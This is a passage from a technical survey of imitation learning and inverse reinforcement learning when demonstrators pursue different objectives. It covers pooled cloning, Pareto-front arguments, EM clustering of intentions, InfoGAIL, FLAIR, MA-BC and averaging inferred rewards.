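Forward KL is lower for the policy that hits the tree half the time, and reverse KL is lower for the one that nearly always goes left. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon's adversarial method minimises, is almost the same for both, which may explain why papers classify it differently. Ke and colleagues class it as mode-covering and report that it interpolates between demonstrations. *Imitation-guided Multimodal Policy Generation from Behaviourally Diverse Demonstrations* (Zhu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2023) classes it as mode-seeking. Because the divergence is symmetric in p and q, minimising it can produce either behaviour, depending on the data and on which policies the learner can represent.

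Zhu and colleagues say that adversarial IRL minimises reverse KL. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a policy's score under the ideal reward was minus its KL divergence from the pooled policy. Adversarial IRL may therefore leave out an expert's behaviour instead of averaging the experts. Zhu and colleagues add that adversarial training sometimes collapses to a narrow range of behaviour simply because it is unstable. Adversarial IRL thus tends to produce the weighted mean that Kim and colleagues report, but does not always do so.

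The choice of divergence matters only if the learner cannot represent the pooled behaviour. If it can match the pool exactly, doing so makes all these divergences zero, so reverse KL would not have helped in the three-action example.

Ke and colleagues argue that losing an expert is better than averaging when the demonstrator has no clear preference between the alternatives, such as passing a tree on the left or on the right. They report that their approximate reverse-KL method settled on one of the demonstrated behaviours more reliably than cloning or the adversarial method. If the experts have different aims, copying one of them faithfully at least gives a non-dominated policy, but the other expert's priorities are lost. The user also does not choose which expert is copied. According to Ke and colleagues, that depends on how training starts and on the proportions of the mixture.

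The learner also has to keep the same expert throughout. In the two-state world, a learner that copied expert 2 in state 1 and expert 1 in state 2 would move at every step and earn (0, 0). Ke and colleagues would prefer to compare whole trajectories for this kind of reason, but the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so their method compares state-action distributions instead. They prove that the divergence between these distributions is never larger than the divergence between trajectories. It can be much smaller. For example, the clone that leaves state 1 after about ten steps matches the pool's occupancy measure perfectly, even though its runs don't look like any expert's.

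*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) approached imitation in the same way, and *A Structured Prediction Approach for Robot Imitation Learning* (2023) later let users choose the divergence, and with it what the paper calls an imitation mode. In practice the choice is more limited than the theory suggests. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey and colleagues, 2020) tried to vary the divergence for learners that see the expert's states but not the actions, and found that minimising f-divergences through reinforcement learning was prone to numerical instability.

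### Experts on the same flat face

In the two-state world, no possible return dominates the average, (5, 4.5). The possible returns fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 9), and the average lies on its outer edge. Averaging the experts over runs therefore does no harm here, even though their aims are about as different as they could be.

Averaging does no harm here because some weighting of the objectives makes both experts optimal. At weights of about (0.47, 0.53), the returns (10, 0) and (0, 9) have the same score, and no policy scores higher. Any average of the two also has that score, so no policy dominates it.

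The converse also holds if policies may randomise. The set of possible returns is then a convex polytope, and every non-dominated point has the highest score for some set of positive weights. If an average of two returns has the highest score, both returns must have it too, because neither can score higher and a lower score for either would pull the average down. So averaging two experts over runs is harmless exactly when some set of positive weights makes both optimal, which means their returns lie on the same flat face of the Pareto front. These weights may differ from both experts' own.

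On the toy road with three actions, fast and slow driving both have the top score at equal weights, so mixing them does no harm. Once coasting is available, fast driving is optimal only if speed has at least 0.75 of the weight, and slow driving only if speed has at most 0.25. No weighting therefore makes both optimal, and the mixture is dominated.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a related result about policies that choose one action in each state. Two such policies are neighbours on the front if, for some weights, the best returns are exactly the line segment between theirs. One neighbour can be turned into the other by changing its action in each state where they differ, one state at a time, and every policy along the way is non-dominated. They prove this by showing that both neighbours choose optimal actions in every state for those weights, so any combination of their choices is optimal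 too.

That step requires good choices even in states a policy never reaches. Expert 1 would move back from state 2, which is a poor choice at the shared weights but doesn't affect expert 1's return because it never goes there. A policy that mixes the experts' choices state by state does reach state 2, so the poor choice affects its return. If expert 1 would stay in state 2 instead, tossing a coin at every step would earn about (0.91, 8.18), which is back on the front but far from the midpoint.

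In one of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' experiments, the harm seems to come from the same source. Their maze has a long stem, where every step carries a 10 per cent risk of ending the run with nothing, and two safe branches, one leading to gold and the other to gems. One expert wants only gold and the other only gems. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that a clone of the pooled data goes back and forth at the fork and keeps running the risk. For that to happen, the experts must also disagree inside the branches. They seem likely to, because runs can begin anywhere, and an expert who wants gold but starts in the gem branch has to turn round. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues say that the experts disagree only at the fork, but that disagreement alone would do no harm, since the clone would send half its runs down each branch and no policy could collect more in total.

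They analyse Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine must trade off time against the value of treasure, and find that an efficient compromise needs little randomness. A policy cloned from a time-saving expert and a treasure-seeking expert randomises in every state where the two disagree. The closest non-dominated policy randomises in only one state, between two adjacent treasures.

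### Teachers who differ only by noise

Averaging may also be the right thing to do if the experts are really trying to do the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that there is one true reward with weights w*. Each teacher i acts optimally for slightly different weights,

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher. The aim is to do well on w*, so there is a single scale of success and no Pareto front to fall behind.

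Their first theorem concerns any policy that closely matches the average features of the recordings. With enough teachers and long enough recordings, its return on w* is, with high probability, within ε of the return from picking a teacher at random for each run. The number of teachers required is

n ≥ 72 · ln(2/δ) · d / ( ε²(1 − γ)² )

where d is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For ten features, γ = 0.9, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of 1 on returns that cannot exceed about 32, this comes to roughly 266,000 teachers, each recorded for 44 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the number may be large, and point to an earlier system built on the ethical judgements of 1.3 million people. The bound is a guarantee, so a learner may need far fewer teachers in practice.

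The second theorem bounds the expected shortfall of a randomly picked teacher's policy from the best policy for w*. The bound grows with the number of features and depends on the size and spread of the noise. It does not shrink as more teachers join, because each teacher optimises slightly wrong weights and a random pick still selects just one of their policies.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the noise in the worst case. Their example has one state and three actions, with features (0.5, 0.5), (1, −c/2) and (−c/2, 1) for some positive c. If the true weights are both v, the first action has reward v and the other two have only v(1 − c/2). The noise still leads some teachers to choose the other two, and for a suitable c a third of the teachers choose each action. Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features, arranged so that a different true reward, with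 a different best action, produces the same three-way split. Even with unlimited data, an algorithm cannot tell which reward is the true one, so for at least one such reward it does no better than a random teacher.

Improvement is possible in easier cases, such as problems with a single state and Gaussian noise. For these, Noothigattu and colleagues look for the weights that would make noisy teachers choose each action as often as the real teachers did. They tested this with 500 teachers, true weights of (1, 1), and three actions worth (1, 1), (2, −c) and (−c, 2). When c is well below 1, most teachers choose one of the last two actions, so copying the most popular choice fails. The fitted weights identified (1, 1) as the best action every time, even when hardly any teacher had chosen it, except when c was very close to zero.

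If we read the two features as objectives, the balanced action corresponds to the compromise in the three-action example. It scores (1, 1), while an even mix of the other two scores 1 − c/2 on both. The method finds it by assuming that all the teachers want the same thing and deviate from it in random directions. If half of them wanted the first objective and half the second, the method could fit the same data, but its single set of weights would not describe any teacher. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that with wildly divergent rewards, the combined policy may not be coherent.

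### When errors cancel

A learner can sometimes do better than any of its sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study this in models trained only to imitate. They first use the linearity argument to prove that, when the experts are equally likely to label each input, a perfect imitator earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

Sampling the model's output at a low temperature avoids this problem. Temperature, τ, controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest outputs. Zhang and colleagues give an output with learned probability q a new probability proportional to exp(q/τ), so in the limit as τ approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable output. They describe this as a majority vote among the experts.

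Suppose a chess position has six legal moves, and each of five players finds the best one 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that none of the others make. Each player is wrong more often than not, but because their blunders differ, the best move makes up 40 per cent of the pooled data and each blunder only 12 per cent. A faithful imitator therefore plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. This rises to 77 per cent at τ = 0.1 and 98 per cent at τ = 0.05.

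To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. From a dataset of about a billion games, they removed those by players rated above a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received only the text of the moves and the result, without the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

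For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from a few positions, where it exceeded 5 points. We would expect this pattern if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, while a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. In support, they found that moves in the same position varied less in datasets with higher rating ceilings. They could measure this only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle game, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Whether or not it is correct, a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the players make.

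Another of their theorems covers experts with different skills, each perfect on some inputs and random on the rest. A low temperature combines their knowledge, because the random answers are spread across the options and the correct answer is therefore the most likely one in the mixture. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later distinguished three ways for a model to surpass its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They also studied which kinds of diversity in the data help.

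Voting helps much less when experts have different aims. If 60 per cent of the data come from the driver who always drives fast, a low temperature produces a car that always drives fast. The vote removes the slow driver's choices as if they were errors, although they reflect a different aim. It also cannot select coasting, because neither driver coasts. Zhang and colleagues similarly say of their own result that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

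### Error or a difference in aims

Whether to average therefore depends largely on why the experts disagree. Averaging is useful when they share an aim and make independent errors. When their aims differ, it is safe only in special cases, such as when their behaviours lie on the same flat face of the Pareto front.

Pooled state-action pairs look the same whether they come from two determined experts or one indecisive agent. Complete runs make it easier to tell which. In the two-state world, each expert leaves state 1 immediately or never, whereas an indecisive agent leaves at varying times. Several runs by the same person would help further, because random errors should vary more from run to run than the person's aims do.

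However, consistent behaviour only suggests a preference and doesn't prove one. A driver who takes the same slow route every day may dislike the motorway or may never have heard of it. Players rated 1500 share weaknesses even though they are trying to win. To call a stable habit an error, we need some idea of what the person was trying to achieve, which is what IRL set out to infer.

In some applications, people will disagree about whether averaging does harm. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest using their method to align an AI system with the values of a society. They defend the assumption of like-minded teachers with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, who compared morality to grammar. People share the underlying rules, but distraction, poor memory and other limitations keep their behaviour from reflecting those rules perfectly. On that view, moral disagreement in the data is largely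 noise, and averaging brings the system closer to the shared rules. Someone who thinks people hold different values would object that the averaged policy may serve none of them well.

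## Separating the experts before learning

If pooling causes the averaging, one remedy is to separate the data by expert before learning. When the recordings identify the driver of each journey, the learner can fit a separate reward or policy to each driver, and each fit is an ordinary single-expert problem. Otherwise, it has to infer which driver produced which data. Pooled state-action pairs do not contain this information, so the learner needs an extra assumption, usually that there are only a few experts and that each journey has a single driver from start to finish.

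### Sorting journeys by intention

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) groups unlabelled journeys by the objective each seems to pursue. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when some labels are missing. EM can be combined with several IRL methods. With maximum-entropy IRL, each intention k has an unknown share of the journeys, pₖ, and unknown reward weights, θₖ. EM starts with a guess at both, then alternates between two steps.

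The expectation step holds the rewards fixed and calculates the probability that journey ζᵢ came from intention k:

zᵢₖ = pₖ · P(ζᵢ | θₖ) / (sum over j of pⱼ · P(ζᵢ | θⱼ))

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and updates the rest. The new share pₖ is the average of zᵢₖ over all journeys, and the new weights solve

maximise over θₖ: sum over i of zᵢₖ · log P(ζᵢ | θₖ)

This is ordinary single-expert IRL, except that journeys more likely to belong to the intention in question get more weight. The two steps repeat until the results converge.

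Suppose the pool from the three-action example consists of five-step journeys, half of them all A and half all B. The first guess is only slightly lopsided, giving A, B and the compromise probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under intention 1, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 under intention 2. A journey of five As is (0.5/0.3)⁵, or about 12.9, times as likely under intention 1, so the expectation step assigns it to intention 1 with probability 0.93. If each action has its own reward, the maximisation step then gives intention 1 probabilities of 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B. The next expectation step assigns the journey to intention 1 with probability above 0.99999.

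Once the experts are separated, the A journeys fit any reward that values both objectives and gives the first more than 5/6 of the weight. The pooled data fit only rewards that penalised both objectives.

With one-step journeys, the same calculation fails to separate the experts. The expectation step assigns each A to intention 1 with probability 0.625, the maximisation step sets the probability of A to 0.625, and the next round changes nothing. Any split explains such data equally well. EM separated the experts in the first case only because each journey repeated one action.

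The result also depends on the starting guess. If both intentions start out identical, EM assigns half of every journey to each, fits both rewards to the whole pool, and returns the average it was meant to avoid. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) therefore clusters the demonstrations by their features and starts EM from those clusters. Someone also has to supply the number of intentions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) instead uses a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows the number of clusters to grow with the data.

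Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated their approach by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator. P(ζ | θ) becomes hard to calculate on larger problems because it requires a sum over all possible journeys.

### Hidden codes in adversarial imitation

InfoGAIL (2017) avoids that calculation by adding a hidden code to Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022), in *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, describe how it works. The policy receives a code i, drawn at random, along with the state. A second network tries to guess the code from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns a bonus when the guess is right:

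reward = −log(1 − D(s, a)) + λ · log P(i | s, a)

As before, D(s, a) is the discriminator's output. P(i | s, a) is the probability that the guessing network assigns to the true code, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The first term makes the policy resemble the pool, and the second makes different codes produce recognisably different behaviour. Ideally, each code makes the policy drive like a single expert.

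The objective doesn't guarantee this. The discriminator isn't given the code, so it tests only whether the combined behaviour of all codes matches the pool. The bonus also discourages behaviour that the experts share. If drivers bound for three destinations leave town by the same road, even a perfect guesser can assign each code a probability of only one third there. Bighashdel and colleagues show that under ideal training the reward for a pair shared equally by m intentions falls by λ log m. With λ = 1 and three destinations, perfect driving on the shared road would receive a reward of log 2 − log 3, or about −0.41, instead of 0.69. This penalty matters only if the policy can avoid the shared road, since otherwise it applies to every policy.

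EM-GAIL also gives the discriminator the code, so each code has to match the demonstrations that probably belong to it. EM-GAIL's developers compared it with InfoGAIL on four simulated robots, whose intentions included moving forwards, moving backwards and reaching for different balls, and on a synthetic driving task. The number of intentions was known in advance. With two balls to reach for, InfoGAIL's guessing network labelled 98.3 per cent of the experts' state-action pairs correctly, against 99.2 per cent for EM-GAIL. With four balls, the figures were 52.4 and 96.8 per cent. These results are limited because the developers were testing their own method and repeated each experiment only four times. The experiments also measured how well each method recovered each intention, but did not test whether another policy would have served several intentions at once.

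Multi-modal inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or MMICRL (2023), separates experts who obey different constraints. For example, one driver might never exceed a certain speed, and another might never change lanes in traffic. A single constraint estimated from all the experts' data might describe neither driver. MMICRL therefore identifies the types of expert from the density of their data and infers a constraint for each type.

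### A shared task and individual strategies

Fully separate rewards waste data. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that if each reward learns from only part of the demonstrations, it is more exposed to the ambiguity of IRL. Their method, FLAIR, and its close relative DMSRD, which Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay (2022) presented in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, divide each reward into two parts:

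R for strategy j = R(task) + α · R(strategy j)

All demonstrations contribute to the task reward, such as getting a table tennis ball over the net. The strategy reward covers what is peculiar to one style, such as topspin, and a penalty on its size pushes anything common to all the styles into the task reward. An earlier method, MSRD, used the same division but needed to know which strategy each demonstration belonged to. FLAIR and DMSRD do not need these labels, and they accept demonstrations one at a time:

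1. When a demonstration arrives, the method tries random mixtures of the policies it already has and keeps the one whose visited states are closest to the demonstration's, as measured by KL divergence.
2. If the match is good enough, it stores the mixture weights and trains no new policy.
3. Otherwise it trains a new policy and strategy reward on the demonstration with adversarial IRL, and keeps whichever of the new policy and the mixture is closer.
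4. It then updates the task and strategy rewards.

The update in the last step includes a rule for demonstrations that only partly resemble a strategy. If a demonstration has a weight of 0.3 on topspin, the topspin reward should make it 30 per cent as probable as the pure topspin demonstration. In a maximum-entropy model, its total topspin reward must then be ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, lower than the pure demonstration's. Treating a mixture weight as a ratio of probabilities is a modelling choice, but it seems to help. Chen and colleagues found that, without this rule, the strategy rewards failed to distinguish the styles in an inverted pendulum task.

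Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR on three simulated control tasks with ten artificial demonstrations each. Its policies earned higher returns than the better of adversarial IRL and MSRD, by 77 per cent on an inverted pendulum, 14 per cent on a lunar lander and 80 per cent on a two-legged walker. They were also closer to the demonstrations than adversarial IRL's policies, but only by about 4 per cent on average. Fitting a mixture took about 78 per cent fewer practice runs than training a policy to the same standard.

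A larger test used 100 demonstrations, five from base policies and 95 from mixtures of those policies. FLAIR represented them all with 17 strategies on the pendulum, 10 on the lander and 6 on the walker. This shows that the library of policies stays small, but the data was bound to suit FLAIR, which also represents demonstrations as mixtures of policies.

The results for DMSRD are less consistent. Jayanthi and colleagues report returns 77 per cent higher than the best alternative on the pendulum and 76 per cent higher on the lander. But they give the lander return for adversarial IRL as −11,546.0, the same number they report for a log-likelihood on the pendulum. Chen and colleagues later gave −7,418.1 for what appears to be the same baseline. If the later figure is correct, the improvement on the lander is about 68 per cent. DMSRD's lander policies were also slightly further from the demonstrations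 than the alternatives, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The most realistic evidence comes from a robot arm that plays table tennis. One person taught it four strokes (push, slice, topspin and lob), and 28 participants then each demonstrated a preferred stroke. The participants watched the robot play FLAIR's best mixture, a deliberately bad mixture and a policy trained from scratch, in random order. The best mixture scored 66.9 for performing the task and 96.6 for matching the participant's style, while the policy trained from scratch scored 56.6 and 90.0.

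### How far a mixture can reach

A robot can mix a library of separate policies by picking one at random before each run, but its expected return is then again a weighted average of the policies' returns. The returns that such mixtures can reach form the convex hull of the policies' returns, which is a line segment for two policies and at most a triangle for three. Whatever the preference weights, a mixture cannot score higher than the best policy in it. A driver who tosses a coin to choose between fast and slow driving therefore never reaches the return of coasting, even if the coin is biased.

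FLAIR and DMSRD instead mix policies by averaging their actions in each state, so the convex-hull argument does not apply to these methods. An action average can be better or worse than anything in the hull, as the earlier examples of speed and steering showed. On the robot arm, blending topspin and slice produced something like a push, which is also a usable stroke.

But both methods choose the mixing weights to imitate a particular demonstration. This would lead them to a better compromise only if somebody had demonstrated something close to it, or by luck.

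### Cloning that pools only where experts agree

Separating the experts completely has a cost even when the learner knows everyone's name. A fast driver and a slow driver both stop at red lights, and a learner that never lets one driver's data inform the other's policy has to learn about red lights twice. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, whose theorem on pooled cloning appeared earlier, propose a method that separates only the data on which the experts conflict. They call it Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning, or MA-BC. It infers no reward, so it is a form of cloning and not of IRL. In its basic form, it takes a separate dataset for each expert and proceeds as follows:

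1. Find every state in which two experts' datasets contain different actions.
2. Remove all data for those states from the pool and call the remainder the common data.
3. For each expert, clone the common data together with that expert's own data.

In the two-state world, the experts' actions conflict in state 1, where expert 1 stays and expert 2 leaves, so each policy learns what to do there from its own expert. Only expert 2 visits state 2, so the data contain no conflict there, and both policies learn to stay. The policies' returns are (10, 0) and (0, 9), the same as the experts', whereas cloning the pooled data gave (5, 4.5).

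One of the copied actions does not match expert 1, who would have moved back from state 2. The error is harmless here because the policy never reaches that state. In general, MA-BC treats experts as agreeing until a conflict appears in the data.

### Neighbours on the front behave alike

Sharing data is worthwhile only if good policies with different aims often take the same actions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues support this assumption with their Pareto path theorem, the result on neighbouring policies described earlier. If neighbours A and B take different actions in k states, changing the action in one state at a time turns A into B in k steps, and every policy along the way is on the Pareto front.

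As we saw, any combination of the neighbours' choices is optimal for their shared weights w, so each change keeps the return on the segment between J(A) and J(B). Now suppose that some policy dominated a point on this segment. Its return would score at least as well under w, so it would also lie on the segment, where no point dominates another because gaining on one objective means losing on another.

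We can close the gap noted earlier, that a policy may act badly in states it never visits, by changing actions in the right order. In the two-state world, changing expert 1's action in state 2 before state 1 avoids the policy that moves at every step. In general, we first change the actions in states that A never reaches, then in those that both policies reach, and finally in those that only A reaches. In this order, every intermediate policy still takes an optimal action in each state it visits.

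The theorem gives no value for k, and it applies only to neighbours, so two experts at opposite ends of the front could disagree almost everywhere. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine test described earlier, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues computed the whole front and found that almost all neighbours differed in exactly one state. They present the theorem as the inspiration for MA-BC, whose guarantee does not depend on it.

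### How much data MA-BC needs

That guarantee limits how far MA-BC's policies can fall short of the front. For expert ℓ, no policy improves on every objective by more than

ε = C · (common states) / (e(1 − γ)²N) + (diverging states) / (e(1 − γ)²Nℓ)

on average over the random data. N is the total number of recorded state-action pairs, Nℓ is the number from expert ℓ, and e is about 2.718. The common states are those in which all the experts would act alike, and the diverging states are the rest.

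Each term comes from counting states missing from the data. If an expert spends a share v of its time in a state, the probability that n samples all miss that state is (1 − v)ⁿ. The error from missing it is proportional to v, so the expected error is proportional to v(1 − v)ⁿ, which is at most 1/(en). Summing over the states gives the bound. Any expert's sample is enough for a common state, so N appears in the first term, but only expert ℓ's own samples are reliable in a diverging state.

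The coefficient C measures overlap. It is the largest ratio, over all common states, of the share of time expert ℓ spends in a state to that state's share of the pooled data. If all the experts visit the common states equally often, C is 1. If the others never visit some common state that expert ℓ visits, C rises to N/Nℓ and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning expert ℓ alone.

In this example, 20 of the 1,000 states are diverging and γ = 0.9. Expert 1 supplied 1,000 pairs and expert 2 supplied 99,000. The table shows the guaranteed upper limit on expert 1's shortfall. The highest possible return on each objective is 10.

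| Method and overlap | Error from common states | Error from diverging states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning expert 1 alone | 36.1 | 0.7 | 36.8 |
| MA-BC, equal visits to common states (C = 1) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| MA-BC, one common state that expert 2 never visits (C = 100) | 36.1 | 0.7 | 36.8 |

A limit above 10 guarantees nothing. With good overlap, adding expert 2's recordings lowers the limit from above 10 to a useful value, even though expert 2 wants something else. The limit in the last row is probably too pessimistic in practice, because C depends only on the worst common state, and one unfamiliar state need not worsen the results in the others.

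Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same two terms, up to a constant factor and a cap for very small datasets. In their construction, each expert spends part of its time in a shared block of states and the rest in a private block. A correct action earns a reward and leads to a new state in the same block, while a wrong action ends all further reward. The learner can only guess between two actions in a state missing from the data, so no algorithm that learns purely from recordings and returns one policy per expert can do better than this bound on every such problem. The result requires one policy per expert because a learner could otherwise return the same good policy twice and ignore one of the experts.

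### When the recordings have no names

MA-BC can also sort the data by expert itself if it has whole journeys. It first marks every state in which the pool contains more than one action. It then builds a graph with a node for each action seen in a marked state, and connects two nodes when both appear in the same journey. For example, if someone turns left at the first fork and right at the second, those two choices are connected. Each connected group should belong to one expert, and cloning proceeds as before.

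This adds an error term proportional to (K − 1)(1 − q)ᴺ, where K is the number of marked states and q is the smallest probability that a sample provides a needed connection. With K = 20, q = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this expression is about 0.0008. For simplicity, the proof treats the connections as independent events.

The method is fragile. With three or more experts, every expert must take a different action in every marked state, because two experts who share a node would merge into one group. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues note that dropping this condition leads to a graph problem with no known efficient solution. An expert who mistakenly takes the other's action at a fork, even once, can also connect the two groups, and the learner is then back to cloning the pooled demonstrations. With EM, a single odd action only makes an assignment less certain.

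### Tests of pooled, isolated and selective cloning

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of three small environments: Deep Sea Treasure, the maze with a dangerous stem, and Resource Gathering, in which an agent collects gold and gems while avoiding enemies. Each environment had two experts, each pursuing one objective. The researchers measured the largest gap to the Pareto front across the objectives, adjusted for scale. Cloning each expert separately converged to the front, unlike cloning the pooled data, and MA-BC converged with less data than separate cloning.

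MA-BC's advantage depended on how much the experts' states overlapped, as the theory predicts. In two of the environments, the researchers varied how often a run began in a random state instead of a fixed one. More random starts led the experts through more of the same states and widened MA-BC's lead. The main comparison used uniformly random starts, which suit the method. Real drivers with different aims may have much less overlap in the states they visit.

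Deep Sea Treasure also shows how MA-BC goes wrong with very little data. With five journeys per expert, the policy meant to save time copied the treasure-seeker's actions in places the time-saver had not visited. In four of those places, it headed away from the nearest treasure. With 50 journeys per expert, the time-saver's own data showed that the two experts conflicted in three of those four places.

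This self-correction relies on two experts visiting exactly the same state, which almost never happens when position and speed vary continuously. The continuous version of MA-BC therefore borrows a state-action pair from another expert if the state lies within a distance δ of one in the learner's own data and the action is similar enough. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues tested it on a simulated quadcopter with one expert that flew fast and one that saved energy. A large δ helped when data were scarce but made results worse when there were more data, because the borrowed actions were slightly wrong and extra data did not correct them. The test for similar actions also used the experts' true controllers, which a real learner would not have. The continuous version is not guaranteed to reach the front.

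### The compromise stays undiscovered

Separation makes each learned policy close to one expert, so the policies are only as good as the experts. If the experts are non-dominated and the sorting works, the learner recovers non-dominated policies. In the three-action example, MA-BC returns one policy that always takes A and another that always takes B, and EM followed by IRL can do the same. A user who wants a balance can toss a coin to choose between the two policies and get half of each objective on average. The compromise would give 5/6 of both, but it appears in neither expert's data.

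The Pareto path theorem suggests searching for such policies by starting from a recovered expert, changing one action, checking that the new policy is still non-dominated, and repeating. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that imitation learning cannot do this because the check requires the rewards, which cloning does not provide.

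## Inferring shared objectives and changing their weights

Cloning leaves a learner with no way to score a policy that nobody demonstrated. IRL produces a reward function for each expert, so the learner can mix the experts' rewards instead of their behaviour. With shares p and 1 − p, the two procedures are:

- Mixing behaviour: follow expert 1's policy on a share p of runs and expert 2's policy on the rest.
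- Mixing rewards: find the policy with the highest return under p · r₁ + (1 − p) · r₂.

Mixing the experts' behaviour averages the returns they already achieve, whereas optimising a mixture of their rewards searches over all policies. On the toy road, suppose r₁ has weights (0.8, 0.2) on speed and energy and r₂ has weights (0.2, 0.8). Their equal average has weights (0.5, 0.5), under which coasting scores 2.5, while fast driving, slow driving and any mixture of the two score 2. Optimising the averaged reward therefore selects coasting, which neither driver did.

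### What a positive weighted sum guarantees

If r₁ and r₂ are weighted sums of the true objectives, so is their average. If the average puts a positive weight on every objective, a policy that maximises it is non-dominated, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. The experts' own weights need not all be positive. For example, if one expert cares only about speed and the other only about energy, the average puts a positive weight on both.

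Weighted sums miss policies that lie in a dent in the front, which can exist only if policies are not allowed to randomise. In the one-state example, the compromise would lie in such a dent if it were worth (0.4, 0.4) instead of (5/6, 5/6). Someone who wanted some of each objective without randomising would then need a different rule, such as maximising the smaller of the two returns.

The guarantee also doesn't determine which non-dominated policy the learner will get. IRL determines a reward only up to a positive multiple, and this multiple affects the average. Suppose the inferred weights are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but the second reward is scaled up twenty times. An equal average then gives the first objective only 14 per cent of the total weight, so the second expert's preferences effectively determine the policy. The learner therefore needs a common scale for the rewards. Potential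 shaping is less of a problem, because the average of two shaping terms is another shaping term and leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Rewards for actions nobody took

All of this assumes that the inferred rewards are weighted sums of the true objectives. In the one-state example with its original values, if w is the weight on the first objective, A scores w, B scores 1 − w and the compromise scores 5/6, so the compromise scores highest for any w between 1/6 and 5/6. The learner does not need to know the experts' weights precisely. The first expert's behaviour implies a weight above 5/6 and the second's a weight below 1/6, so averaging them equally gives a weight between 5/12 and 7/12, well inside that range.

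Suppose the learner infers a separate reward for each action, giving 1 to the action an expert always takes and 0 to the others. The compromise scores 0 under both experts' rewards. Under the averaged reward, A scores p, B scores 1 − p and the compromise still scores 0, so it is not optimal for any p.

Knowing the objectives is not quite enough either. If the weights θ₁ and θ₂ can have either sign, A beats the compromise whenever θ₁ > 5θ₂, so θ₂ can be negative. Abbeel and Ng's rule picks the weights of length 1 that give the demonstrations the largest lead over the alternatives. With B and the compromise as the alternatives to A, these weights are (0.20, −0.98). The fitted reward therefore treats the second objective as harmful, although the first expert was indifferent to it. The second expert's fitted weights are (−0.98, 0.20), and the average of the two sets is negative on both objectives.

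| Reward inferred for expert 1 (expert 2's is the mirror image) | Average reward of A and B | Average reward of the compromise | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, such as (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.83 | Compromise |
| Largest-margin weights, (0.20, −0.98) | −0.39 | −0.65 | A or B |
| One number per action | 0.5 | 0 | A or B |

Only the learner in the first row finds the compromise, because it is given how much of each objective every action brings and that more of each is good. Averaging rewards requires some assumption of this kind to infer the rewards of actions that were not demonstrated from those that were.

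### How learned rewards generalise

When nobody has listed the features, a neural network can carry reward to new situations by treating similar ones alike. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, do this for robots that have few demonstrations of the task they must learn but many of related tasks. Their reward has two parts:

R = d(s, a) + λ · [ p(s) − p(s′) ]

The discriminator d takes as input a demonstration of a task, a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert at that task would choose the action in that state. It trains on every task, so it can use what the tasks have in common. The function p estimates how many steps a state is from the nearest state an expert visited, so the bracketed term rewards the robot for getting closer to states that experts visited.

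On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, this method succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 26.1 per cent for a version of adversarial IRL trained on the same range of tasks. Liu and Zhang used only five random seeds, and some results varied widely, but the gap is large. They also tested DVD, an earlier discriminator that learns only from demonstrations and stays fixed while the policy trains. Its average success rate was 14.6 per cent, which they attribute to policies exploiting its errors. A learner that optimises an averaged reward could exploit errors in the same way, because it is designed to search where there are no demonstrations.

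Liu and Zhang's reward generalises well, but in a way that would not help to find a compromise. It is split into recognition and guidance rather than objectives and weights, and both parts favour behaviour that resembles an expert's. In the one-state example, the discriminator would learn to classify the compromise as non-expert behaviour.

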